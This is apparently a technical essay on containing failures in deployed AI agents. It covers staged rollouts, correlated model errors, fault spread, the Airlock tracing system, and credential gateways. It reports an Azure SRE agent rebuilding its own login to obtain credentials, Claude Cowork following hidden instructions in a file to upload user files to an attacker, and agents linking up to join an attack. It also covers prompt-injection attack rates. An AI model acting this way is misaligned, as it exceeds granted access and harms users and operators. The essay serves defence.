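A system has static stability if its data plane keeps working when its control plane fails. For most of the October AWS outage, for example, EC2 could not reliably launch new virtual servers, but those already running stayed healthy throughout. According to BTW Media, Google similarly reported that the main failure in its own incident did not directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources.

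A company benefits from static stability only if it already has the resources it needs. If its recovery plan is to launch replacement servers, it depends on the control plane during an outage, when the control plane may also be failing. Keeping spare servers running avoids this, but the company pays for capacity it rarely uses.

The protection can also be temporary. The credentials of some Redshift clusters (groups of servers that work together) expired during the AWS outage. Redshift's automation tried to replace their servers, but EC2 could not launch new ones, so the clusters became unavailable. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than a day after the original fault.

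Static stability may also keep a harmful agent working when the control plane fails. During Cloudflare's November outage, many customers could not log in to change their settings, but those with an active session or an API token still had access. An agent with such a token might have kept its access while the person responsible for it was locked out. Such a lockout would increase t, the time it takes to stop the agent, in the earlier formula for the most harm an agent can do.

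Short-lived credentials reduce this risk, since an agent that cannot renew its credential eventually loses access. But they also make harmless agents depend on the control plane. AWS's service for issuing temporary credentials had errors twice during the October outage, which could have interrupted any agent that needed a new credential. An operator could reasonably accept interruptions for an agent that makes payments and give longer-lived credentials to one that only reads public documents.

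### Amazon's incidents with AI-assisted work

It can be hard to establish whether an AI tool caused an outage. The Financial Times blamed the December 2025 AWS disruption on the coding agent Kiro, while Amazon blamed a misconfigured role. Four people familiar with the disruption told the newspaper that it lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder. Amazon employees also told the newspaper about a second incident involving an AI tool.

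Amazon said the affected service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. It said no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and it called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". The Standard reports that an AWS spokesperson told Reuters the event was brief. Amazon's published reply gives no duration, so it does not show whether the disruption lasted 13 hours.

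Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. A second person may catch an excessive permission before an agent can use it, but reviewers can become careless, as people do when approving an agent's commands. Amazon has not published enough detail to show how much peer review would have helped.

A second dispute concerned Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early 2026. Ars Technica (2026), under a headline announcing that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes, carried the newspaper's account of a briefing note for an internal meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses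 of generative AI for which safeguards were not yet fully established. Fortune (2026) cites CNBC as reporting that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting.

Amazon said that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance, but denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, contradicting the Ars Technica headline. This was Amazon's second public correction of the Financial Times in three weeks, according to *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026).

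The note is evidence that someone at Amazon considered AI-assisted changes a factor, but it does not show how much they contributed. Its author may have been mistaken, and the deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment. Amazon knows more about the incidents than outsiders do, but it sells AI coding tools, so it has a commercial reason to play down their role.

Even so, Amazon acknowledged that its systems had let an engineer's error have a "broader impact than it should have". The engineer acted on advice from the AI tool, so restricting the tool's permissions would not have prevented the outage. Releasing the engineer's change in stages could have limited the damage, whether the bad idea came from the tool or the engineer.

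### Changing many agents at once

An operator may run each agent in its own sandbox and still give them all the same model, system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every task) and tool descriptions. A change to any of these can reach every agent at once. Even a small edit, such as shortening "refund only after the item is returned" to "refund returned items promptly", may lead some agents to pay refunds before the items arrive.

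An operator that writes its own system prompt can always release changes to it in stages. The operator should number each version and store it with a record of the model and tool versions engineers tested it with, since a prompt that works well with one model may not work with the next. An agent in the middle of a task should normally finish with the prompt version it started with.

An operator's ability to release a new model gradually depends partly on the model's supplier. If the supplier offers fixed versions, the operator can move, for example, 2% of its agents to the new model while the rest keep the old one. If the supplier offers only a name that always points to its latest model, the supplier decides when every agent changes. An operator may also be unable to go back once the supplier withdraws an old version, so it should begin testing the replacement well before then.

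Outside tool suppliers can cause the same problem by rewriting the descriptions that agents read when choosing a tool. The operator can keep an approved copy of each description and block the tool if the text changes, but this does not detect a change in what the tool does. An operator can roll out that kind of change gradually only if the supplier keeps the old version running alongside the new one.

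Keeping the model version fixed does not protect an operator from changes to the systems around the model. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 a settings change to a safety filter disrupted all the Gemini models offered through its Vertex AI platform, from Gemini 2.0 to previews of Gemini 3.0, for one hour and 58 minutes. The change also affected several products that depend on Gemini, including an AI agent for Google Cloud's customer support. Choosing an older Gemini version would not have avoided the fault, because every version used the same filter. Google reversed the change and said it would add mandatory validation checkpoints to its releases.

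That failure produced error messages, which monitoring software can count. A badly instructed agent may complete every request without producing an error message and still do the wrong thing. Operators need to measure results, such as the number of refunds per task or how often people reverse an agent's decisions, and have someone check a sample of completed work.

This can take a long time. Suppose a company has 200 refund agents, each handling 100 tasks a day, and a new model wrongly issues an average of one refund per thousand tasks. If the company gives the model to two agents, they will take 15 days to complete the 3,000 tasks needed for a 95% chance of at least one wrong refund, and a reviewer must still recognise it. If the company switches all 200 agents at once, the model will issue about 20 wrong refunds a day. Detecting the fault takes longer with a staged release, but the model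 would issue about three wrong refunds in the 15 days, compared with about 300.

Reversing a release does not recover money the agents have already spent, so the first agents to receive a new version should do work that people can undo, or have a small spending allowance that does not refill. The operator should also check what the agents have saved, because an agent returned to its old prompt may still read incorrect notes it wrote under the new one.

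If a supplier does not offer fixed versions, an operator can run the same test tasks every day and look for changes in the results. These tests may reveal a new version only after every agent has started using it. The operator could then suspend the agents' permission to take irreversible actions until it has tested the new version.

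## Faults that agents share or pass to one another

Releasing changes in stages protects agents from a bad new version, but agents can also fail together when nobody has changed anything. Cells fail separately because they share no data and never call one another. But a company's agents often run on the same model, so an instruction that misleads one will probably mislead the rest. They also read one another's messages, notes and files, so one agent can build on another's mistake. Using models from several companies reduces shared mistakes, but by much less than it would if the models failed independently. An operator can stop a mistake from spreading by recording what each agent reads, though researchers have made this work only in small systems whose agents do not try to evade it.

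### Different models, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choice. On a second set of questions, most with nine wrong options, the study compared 349 models. Pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

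Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. But more accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. An operator that upgrades its models can therefore expect fewer errors, but a larger share of those that remain may coincide. One reason may be that the questions good models still miss have an especially tempting wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and often attributes this to an attractive but incorrect choice.

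People's mistakes vary more than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three older models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. A company that replaces a team of people with agents may lose this variety even if each agent is as accurate as the person it replaces.

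Kim and colleagues simulated how agreement between models could affect job applicants when many companies use models to choose among them. Each company interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 companies ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each company used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of that agreement may be justified, because some applicants suit a job better than others. But a qualified applicant whom one model underrates could have trouble finding a company whose model ranks them higher.

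Multiple-choice tests may overstate agreement, since an agent usually has more than a few possible actions. Programming tests allow more variety. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that twelve models had written for 224 problems. It simulated a vote in which a group of programs passed a test if most of its members did. Voting in groups of five raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figure was less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt, so giving copies of one model different instructions is a poor substitute for using different models.

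*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a more encouraging experiment, in which a vote among three agent-written versions of a program reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. But it warns that coming from different vendors is weak evidence that models are independent, because vendors train on much of the same public text and sometimes adapt the same base models.

Evidence is mixed on how much sharing a vendor matters for whether models make the same errors. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), sharing a vendor did not predict shared errors, and two highly capable models from different companies failed together more than two weak ones from the same company. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a small difference. On a mixture of tests, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within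 a vendor's family of models and 0.46 between families.

Chen also found that all 67 models in his test, from 21 providers, missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. This would almost never have happened if the models had failed independently. Even a calculation that accounted for how often each pair failed together predicted only about 2%. An operator that checks models two at a time may therefore underestimate the risk that they all fail at once. The result comes from one company's preprint and rests on only 17 problems, a few of which could have had wrong answer keys.

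### Using one model to check another

A majority vote can do worse than the best model alone. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct models were often in the minority.

An operator that wants to prevent harm can instead let any one model veto an action. A harmful action then gets through only if every model misses it. This also blocks more legitimate actions, since a single mistaken objection is enough to stop one. Chen's result implies that some errors may still get past every available model.

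When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A grader accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. An operator that has one model review another's actions should therefore test the two together on actions known to be harmful, because their separate error rates do not show how many mistakes they share.

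### Instructions that mislead many agents

Attackers can hide malicious instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent reads, a technique called indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

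These rates are the share of attempts that worked, so they do not indicate how many agents one successful attack would affect. An attacker can try different malicious emails on one copy of a model until one works, then send that email to 200 agents. If the agents all have the same model, instructions and tools, most of them may obey it. If each agent instead had an independent 0.5% chance of obeying the email, it would mislead one of the 200 on average.

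Using different models gives partial protection. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on weak models rarely succeeded against robust ones. Adding a weaker model just for variety could therefore give attackers an easier target without stopping many of the strongest attacks. In an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), models from the same provider or family had similar weaknesses, so an operator that wants a backup model should probably choose one from a different provider and family.

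### Why more agents do not dilute a shared fault

Insurers can predict the average loss on thousands of separate houses better than the loss on one, because unrelated fires average out. An earthquake that damages every house does not average out. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a similar result for agents that share a model. They write the harm from agent k as

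L_k = a_k·J + ξ_k.

J is a common shock, such as a bad model update, that equals M with probability p and zero otherwise. The number a_k measures how strongly the shock affects agent k, and ξ_k, which has mean μ, is the harm from that agent's own unrelated mistakes.

Nagaraj and Lee then calculate the average harm per agent in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. If the a_k average 1, this approaches

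M·p/(1 − τ) + μ

as the number of agents grows, where τ is 0.95 for the worst 5%. In their example, M is 1, p is 3% and μ is 0.15, so the expected harm per agent is 0.18. The shock occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5% of cases, which makes the average harm in those cases 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. Adding agents does not reduce it. Without the shock, the agents' separate mistakes would average out and the figure would fall towards 0.15.

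The proof assumes that the agents' own mistakes are independent and have finite variance, that the shock has a fixed size, and that its probability is no greater than the share of worst cases considered. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers are illustrative. The conclusion follows almost directly from assuming that a shock reaches the whole group, an assumption much like the shared-fault term in the earlier formula for cells. An operator therefore needs to find out how many of its agents a real shock would reach.

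Suppose the operator divides the agents equally between two models, each with an independent 3% chance of a shock. The average harm in the worst 5% of cases falls only from 0.75 to about 0.66. The chance that all the agents are hit falls from 3% to 0.09%, but the chance that at least half of them are hit rises from 3% to nearly 6%. As with cells, the operator gets smaller failures more often. The measurements of shared errors suggest that real shocks would not be fully independent, so the benefit would be smaller.

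Agents with different models could also become riskier together if they relied more on one another under pressure. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, if each agent adds half of the other agents' average harm to its own during a crisis but none in normal conditions, average harm doubles from 0.15 to 0.30, even though the agents share no model or tool. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether agents defer more under stress. They cite an experiment in which language models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for financial professionals, which suggests that models are not especially deferential in ordinary conditions.

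### When a fault spreads

Agents often work together by design, but they may also find connections that their operator did not intend. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep separate communicated through a shared resource, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Nagaraj and Lee use a model from the study of epidemics to estimate how far a fault will spread. Suppose each agent is connected to an average of c others, and a fault has probability q of passing along each connection. The branching ratio is

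β = c·q.

If each agent is connected to four others and a fault passes along 20% of connections, one faulty agent affects 0.8 others on average (β = 0.8). Those affect another 0.64, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five agents including the first. This total is the same whether the company runs a thousand agents or ten thousand.

If the fault passes along half of the connections, β is 2. A large outbreak then becomes possible, and the share S of agents it reaches is the positive solution of

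S = 1 − e^(−βS),

which is about 80%. About one fault in five dies out before it gets that far. Below a ratio of one, a fault normally stays small. Above one, it can reach a substantial share of the agents however many there are.

Dividing the agents into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to about 20% of all agents, but an attacker who started a fault in all four could still reach 80%. The groups must also be isolated in every respect, because the effects of different connections add up. Suppose shared tools and credentials give a ratio of 0.8, and messages that persuade other agents to take the same harmful action add 0.4. Neither would cause a large outbreak alone, but the total is 1.2, enough for a fault to reach about 31% of the agents.

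Adding the ratios assumes that an agent persuaded by a message can then also spread the fault through tools. If it can only forward the message, the threshold depends on the larger ratio, which is still below one. Nagaraj and Lee think adding them is often realistic where agents share a workspace, because the harmful action may be writing something that other agents will read.

One recommendation is to limit which agents may send messages to which others. An operator can also label each message with its origin and ensure that a request from another agent does not carry the user's authority. Separating networks and credentials, by contrast, does not make a misleading message less persuasive.

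The calculation assumes that there are very many agents, that they are connected at random, and that each connection passes on the fault independently. But real agents may all read the same notes file. One bad entry there could reach every agent in a single step, even if the average ratio is below one.

### How Airlock traces a fault

*Airlock* describes an experimental system that tries to stop a fault after it has begun to spread. Every computer in the system runs a program that handles its agents' messages, shared files and outside actions. The agents hold no device credentials, so they cannot operate a device such as a lamp without this program.

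Airlock records what each agent reads and produces. A central coordinator combines these records into a map that links every output to the tasks that used it. When an alert identifies a faulty output, the coordinator follows the links forward and marks as tainted each task that read the output, then what those tasks produced, then the tasks that read those outputs, and so on. A task that read a file before the fault entered it stays unmarked. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, Airlock treats everything the agent received as used.

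By default, Airlock then quarantines the affected work. It pauses every tainted task, removes the task's ability to send anything out, and holds its files and pending actions. Other tasks continue.

Quarantine can stop more than necessary, so Airlock also offers a narrower method. The operator first decides which actions need protection, such as device commands but not chat replies. The coordinator then finds every route by which a tainted task could lead to a protected action, and the ways to block each route, such as pausing a task, stopping it from sending data or revoking one permission. It estimates how much healthy work each option would interrupt, then chooses the combination that blocks every route with the least estimated interruption, known as a minimum cut.

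The block must also take effect in time. The coordinator counts it only if

current time + planning allowance + delivery time < earliest time of the harmful action.

By default, the planning allowance is 0.05 seconds and the delivery time is 0.4 seconds. A block could therefore stop a lamp command due in one second, but Airlock would not rely on it to stop a command due in 0.3 seconds. In a test with four-second delays, a version that ignored deadlines let a harmful action through in one of 12 runs, while the full version let none through.

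Agents may keep working while the coordinator calculates the cut, so the map can become outdated. Airlock adds temporary restrictions around the affected tasks, waits until the computers confirm them and the records are up to date, and then lifts the restrictions it no longer needs. In the main tests, this took a median of 0.18 seconds. Harmful actions can still get through during that time, but Airlock's developers prove that none can get through afterwards if their assumptions hold.

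### The smart-home tests

In a controlled test, a planner gave a household assistant a device schedule with one corrupted entry. The assistant answered users' questions and operated a desk lamp. It kept the schedule in memory, so the error could affect every later request. A separate automation agent operated two other devices and never read the schedule.

In the late-alert version, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, seven lamp commands based on the bad schedule had typically gone through. The table gives averages for what happened afterwards.

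| Response to the alert | Tainted lamp commands | Tainted answers | Automation agent's commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future connections | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Stop the faulty agent's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock's quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock's cheapest cut | 0 | 33 | 10 |

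Blocking the schedule achieved nothing because the assistant had already read it. Blocking all device commands protected the lamp but also stopped the automation agent, which was not at fault. Airlock protected the lamp without stopping the automation agent.

Stopping the whole team worked just as well as quarantine in this test, because the fault had not spread beyond the team. In a broader set of 54 workflow runs, faults often spread between teams, and stopping one team prevented all further harmful actions in only 15 runs, while both of Airlock's methods did so in all 54.

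The least disruptive cut revoked the assistant's permission to operate the lamp but let it keep answering questions. Those answers still relied on the bad schedule, and no method produced a correct answer after the late alert. Whether to keep the assistant running depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. When an accurate alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, simply blocking the schedule led to 45 correct answers out of 45, while Airlock's two methods each averaged nine.

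*Airlock* also reports 161 runs in which language models prepared meeting rooms using a shared calendar. In every run where researchers corrupted a booking, the model that read it accepted it, across all six sets of models tested. In 20 runs without containment, four of the models took a total of 75 wrong actions after the alert. With Airlock, no model took any. When the corrupted booking had reached every meeting room, quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered, while the minimum cut let the assistant answer five correctly.

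### Stopping one agent or the whole workflow

Existing agent software usually lets an operator cancel one task or all of them. Airlock's developers compared their system with A2A, Google's software for agents that exchange tasks. Cancelling the faulty agent prevented all further harmful actions in only 12 of 42 runs, because other agents had already used its output. Cancelling every agent prevented them in all 42 runs but lost all the at-risk work that the fault had not affected.

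Airlock's quarantine and cheapest cut also succeeded in all 42 runs. Quarantine kept a median of 83% of the healthy work and the cut kept 100%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The cut did clearly better when a fault spread very quickly, keeping 100% of the work compared with 54% for quarantine. Quarantine is simpler and needs fewer control messages, so it may be enough for operators whose agents rarely pass work to one another.

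LangGraph, a tool for building agent workflows, can rerun a workflow from a point before the fault. This prevented the harmful actions but repeated 25 external actions, which carries the same risk of duplicate payments as other retries.

These comparisons favour Airlock, but its developers chose the workflows and ran the tests. They also gave every method a correct alert naming the source of the fault, which an operator might not have.

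### What Airlock needs

Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 cases in which an agent exceeded its permissions or time limit. But a wrong calendar entry breaks neither limit, so something else has to detect it. An alert may also identify only a symptom, such as a lamp that turns on at the wrong time. In simulations, Airlock ranked the true source first in 37% of such cases and among the top three in 97%. If it started from the symptom alone, it could miss other branches of work with the same source, which led to harmful actions in all nine runs of one workflow.

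Airlock's threat model covers agents that malfunction or obey malicious instructions, but not agents that adapt their behaviour to avoid its controls. If two agents found a way to communicate outside the recorded channels, the coordinator could not trace what passed between them.

Airlock, like a gateway, cannot stop requests that bypass it, so every outside action must pass through software that the operator runs. Airlock also cannot trace data through another company's agents unless that company runs the software too.

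The coordinator must also keep up with the records, and in stress tests with 63 agents it could not. When these agents ran at 63 separate sites, the records arrived with typical delays of 52 to 91 seconds. Across all the stress tests, only one of 22 runs avoided further harmful actions after the alert. Airlock never wrongly reported that it had contained a fault, but this did not undo actions that had already gone through.

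Even when Airlock contains a fault, it leaves others to reverse completed actions and correct agents' memories. It can also make repairs harder, because it tracks what agents have read rather than what influenced them. In a trial with three coding agents, one agent read outdated text on three occasions, and Airlock eventually marked 11 of the 22 entries on their shared message board as tainted. It also marked agents that read the faulty text to fix it.

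An operator can depend less on tracing by giving each customer's agents separate memory and files, much as each cell has its own database. A bad entry in one customer's notes then cannot mislead an agent working for another. However, agents also lose access to useful information that other customers' agents have found, such as the solution to a problem several customers share. The operator could have a person check such solutions, then release them to a few customers' agents before the rest.

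## Gateways that check an agent's actions before they leave

An operator can decide which of its agents' requests reach a bank, even though it cannot rewrite the bank's software. It sends every request through a gateway that holds the credentials, checks each action against fixed rules and counts what the agent has already done. The gateway can limit which calls an agent makes, how many, and what they contain. It cannot control what the outside service does with a permitted call or stop an action that bypasses the gateway. Large companies already run gateways like this, but the most detailed test results come from a preprint by one researcher.

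### The path of a refund

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to refund $40 for a broken lamp, and an outside payment company handles the shop's refunds. The model writes a request that names the refund tool, the order and the amount. The program running the agent sends this request to the gateway.

The gateway first uses a signed token, which the model cannot forge, to identify the agent and whom it is acting for. It then looks for a rule that covers the request. In an example from Brooker, the refund agent may use the refund tool for amounts under $500, so the $40 refund passes. If the agent asked for $600, the gateway would refuse and the payment company would never receive the request.

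But the agent could request two $300 refunds that each satisfy the rule, so the gateway also needs a record of earlier actions. It checks that nobody has already refunded this order and that the agent has enough allowance left. It subtracts the $40 before forwarding the request so that another agent cannot spend the same money in the meantime.

Finally, the gateway adds the shop's credential for the payment company, sends the request, logs the decision and passes the reply back. The agent never sees the credential. If the gateway refuses a request, the agent receives an error and may look for another way to finish the task, so the refusal works only if there is no other way.

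### Brooker's box

Brooker, who works on agent safety at AWS, calls this arrangement a box. The agent runs in an isolated environment whose network settings let it contact only the gateway, the one hole in the box. The gateway's rules must be deterministic, meaning the same request always produces the same result.

Brooker argues that the rules belong outside the agent because agents are useful for their flexibility. A conventional workflow gets stuck when it meets a case its developers did not plan for, whereas an agent finds a way around the problem. Safety instructions inside the agent have to restrict that flexibility, and it is hard to guarantee what a flexible agent will do. A rule at the gateway applies regardless of what the model has read or concluded. Brooker agrees that careful prompting makes agents cheaper and more successful, but he does not think it is enough for safety.

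This argument holds even without an attacker or a confused model. In *Music To Build Agents By*, Brooker compares agents to the enchanted broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which keeps fetching water after the basin is full. He considers this persistence the most common problem, and expects limits to become more important as models take on longer tasks.

However, a gateway guarantees only what its rules state. A $500 limit will always stop a $600 refund, but the limit itself may be wrong, and a smaller refund may still be undeserved. The guarantee also depends on the network settings. Brooker writes that agents cannot bypass AWS's gateway because the environment they run in blocks all other traffic. But AWS lets operators choose which networks that environment can reach, so an operator who allows open internet access gives agents a way around the gateway.

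### AWS's gateway

AWS made its rule-checking feature for gateways generally available in March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the gateway checks each request against the operator's rules before allowing access to a tool. The rules can refer to the user's identity and to details of the request, such as a refund amount. AWS logs every decision so that security staff can review it.

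Operators write the rules in Cedar, AWS's language for permissions. According to AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, Cedar denies any action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. The order of the rules makes no difference. A finance team could therefore forbid refunds to closed accounts without studying every other team's rules.

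An operator can also describe a rule in ordinary English, and AWS converts it to Cedar. AWS then uses automated reasoning to check for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. This can catch a rule that accidentally allows every refund, but a person still has to check that the rule matches what the company meant.

Some checks need information that isn't in the request. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes custom code that operators can run before or after each tool call. For example, such code could look up an order's purchase price and compare it with the refund.

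Rules about identity and request details apply to one action at a time, so they would not catch the two $300 refunds. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes a later addition, temporal policies, which apply to an agent's actions over time. Operators write these policies in Dogwood, a language based on Cedar, and the agent cannot see them. AWS has since introduced another service, Greenlight. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as using automated reasoning to block tool calls that violate a company's policies.

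### Credentials that the agent can use but not hold

Microsoft changed how it handles credentials after mistakes by its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs problems in cloud systems. In an early test, the agent's temporary access to GitHub expired. The agent read the source code of the program that ran it, reconstructed the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk. Although nobody had attacked it, the agent had replaced the credential Microsoft chose for it with one it obtained itself.

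Microsoft now runs the agent's code in a small virtual machine and keeps login credentials outside it. When a program in the virtual machine needs to log in, it receives a placeholder. The proxy that relays the machine's network traffic replaces the placeholder with a short-lived credential as the request leaves. Each placeholder works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A placeholder for updating one GitHub project does not work for another, and a copy saved to disk is useless.

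An operator that keeps the credential in a gateway can also impose limits that the outside service does not offer. PocketOS's token for managing web domains could also delete volumes. A gateway could have held that token and forwarded only requests to add or remove domains, so the agent's request to delete the production volume would have failed. But this would have worked only if PocketOS had also removed every copy of the token from files the agent could read.

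Secrets can also reach an agent as ordinary data. Microsoft's agent once found a credential in a customer's code, repeated it in its report, and stored a copy in its memory with a note that the credential was off limits. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them.

If one gateway holds every credential, an attacker who took it over could act on all the connected services, and an outage could stop every agent. An operator can reduce both risks by giving each group of agents its own gateway, with only the credentials that group needs, much as a cloud provider divides a service into cells.

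### A leak through a permitted address

A network filter can approve a destination and still let data reach the wrong person. Anthropic learned this when an outside party reported a flaw in Claude Cowork. Cowork's filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to work. A malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the address.

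Anthropic concluded that allowing an address grants access to every function there. Cowork needed to reach the company's servers to run the model, but the same address accepted file uploads to any customer's account.

Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that inspects requests to Anthropic's servers and passes only those carrying the session's own token. A request with an attacker's key now fails, even though the address is correct. The proxy runs inside Cowork's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. But Microsoft warns that an agent may interfere with any control it can reach, so Anthropic must ensure that code in the virtual machine cannot alter or bypass the proxy.

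Anthropic wrote the failed filter itself, which is a reason to keep a gateway's code simple and test it as thoroughly as the sandbox.

### Limits on the websites an agent can use

A browser agent needs similar restrictions because it may have access to every site where the user is logged in. A browser's same-origin policy normally prevents one website from reading data on another, but an agent that works across several sites can carry data between them. Instructions on a malicious page might therefore cause the agent to copy the user's email into a web form.

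*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design for limiting this. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. An agent shopping for dinner might read a recipe site and fill a basket at a supermarket, but it could not open the user's bank account. If the agent proposes a new site, a separate check decides whether the site is relevant to the task. That check has no access to web page content, so a malicious page cannot directly influence it.

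Chrome enforces the lists, but it uses a model to judge which sites are relevant, so it could still add the wrong one. The lists also do not stop the agent from passing private data from a site it may read to a site where it may type, if both are part of the task. Chrome asks the user to confirm payments and messages. It also restricts model-written web addresses to known public ones, since an address can contain private data.

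Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent could type as well as read. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington paper, tested Chrome and other browsers in early 2026 and found that protection between sites often depended on whether the agent resisted malicious instructions. The researchers stole data across sites using ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and found the conditions for the same attack in Chrome with Gemini. Google may have strengthened its limits since then.

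### Permissions that narrow with each delegation

An agent may divide a task among helpers, which may have helpers of their own. If every helper inherits all the first agent's permissions, an attacker who misleads any helper can do as much damage as one who misleads the first agent. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, proposes a gateway that narrows permissions at each delegation.

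The gateway creates a signed record at the start of a session, listing the resources, types of action and kinds of data that the task may involve. A helper receives only the permissions that its parent has and its own role allows. For example, if the parent may read and edit customer records, and the helper's role allows reading customer records and sending email, the helper may only read customer records. The helper must obey its parent's prohibitions as well as its own.

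To narrow permissions automatically, software must determine which of two permissions is narrower. This is easy in an example from *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), where one permission covers a single customer case and the other covers all support records. But *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that no general ordering of permissions exists, so each field has to define its own.

Muruaga also gives each session a budget that limits delegation steps, total blast radius, irreversible actions, data sensitivity, combinations of actions across domains, and computing cost. In one test, a budget of two transfers blocked a third.

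For the blast-radius ceiling, the operator gives each resource a score from 0 to 1. The score depends on how many people or systems the resource affects, how hard damage would be to reverse and how sensitive the data is. Let R_i be the resources that agent i in the chain may use, β_i its ceiling and u_i the amount already used. Muruaga defines the agent's blast radius as the set of permitted resources whose scores fit within the remaining budget:

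BR_i = {r in R_i : blast(r) ≤ β_i − u_i}.

Comparing each helper with its parent proves that this set cannot grow. Permissions only narrow, so the helper has no resources that its parent lacks. The helper's ceiling is no higher than its parent's, and all the parent's past use counts against the helper from the start, so the helper has no more budget left than the parent. The parent can therefore reach everything the helper can. The same comparison holds for the helper's own helpers, and so on down the chain.

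Suppose the parent agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.2. By default, Muruaga lowers the ceiling by 30% at each step, so the helper's ceiling is 0.7. The table uses Muruaga's illustrative scores and assumes both agents have permission to use every resource.

| Resource | Score | Parent, with 0.8 left | Helper, with 0.5 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | 0.14 | Within reach | Within reach |
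| Shared team document | 0.40 | Within reach | Within reach |
| Customer's personal record | 0.72 | Within reach | Out of reach |
| Production database | 0.88 | Out of reach | Out of reach |

The operator estimates the scores. If the operator mistakenly scored the production database at 0.3, the proof would still hold, but the helper could reach the database.

### Helpers working side by side

Muruaga's proof covers a single chain, so it does not limit what several helpers of the same parent can do together. Suppose the parent in the table creates three helpers, each with 0.5 left, and each edits a shared document scored at 0.40. Together they use 1.2, more than the parent's 0.8, but every chain still satisfies the theorem. Muruaga requires helpers to inherit what their parent has used, but does not specify a shared counter for them.

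An operator could add a shared counter by adding each helper's actions to the parent's total and applying that total to all the parent's helpers. The first edit would bring the total to 0.6, leaving each helper only 0.1, so the gateway would refuse the second edit.

The operator could also divide the budget in advance. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires that the budgets of helpers working at the same time add up to no more than their parent's remaining budget. The gateway can enforce separate budgets only if it can tell the helpers apart. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026) reports that AWS has announced a service that gives every agent and helper its own verifiable identity.

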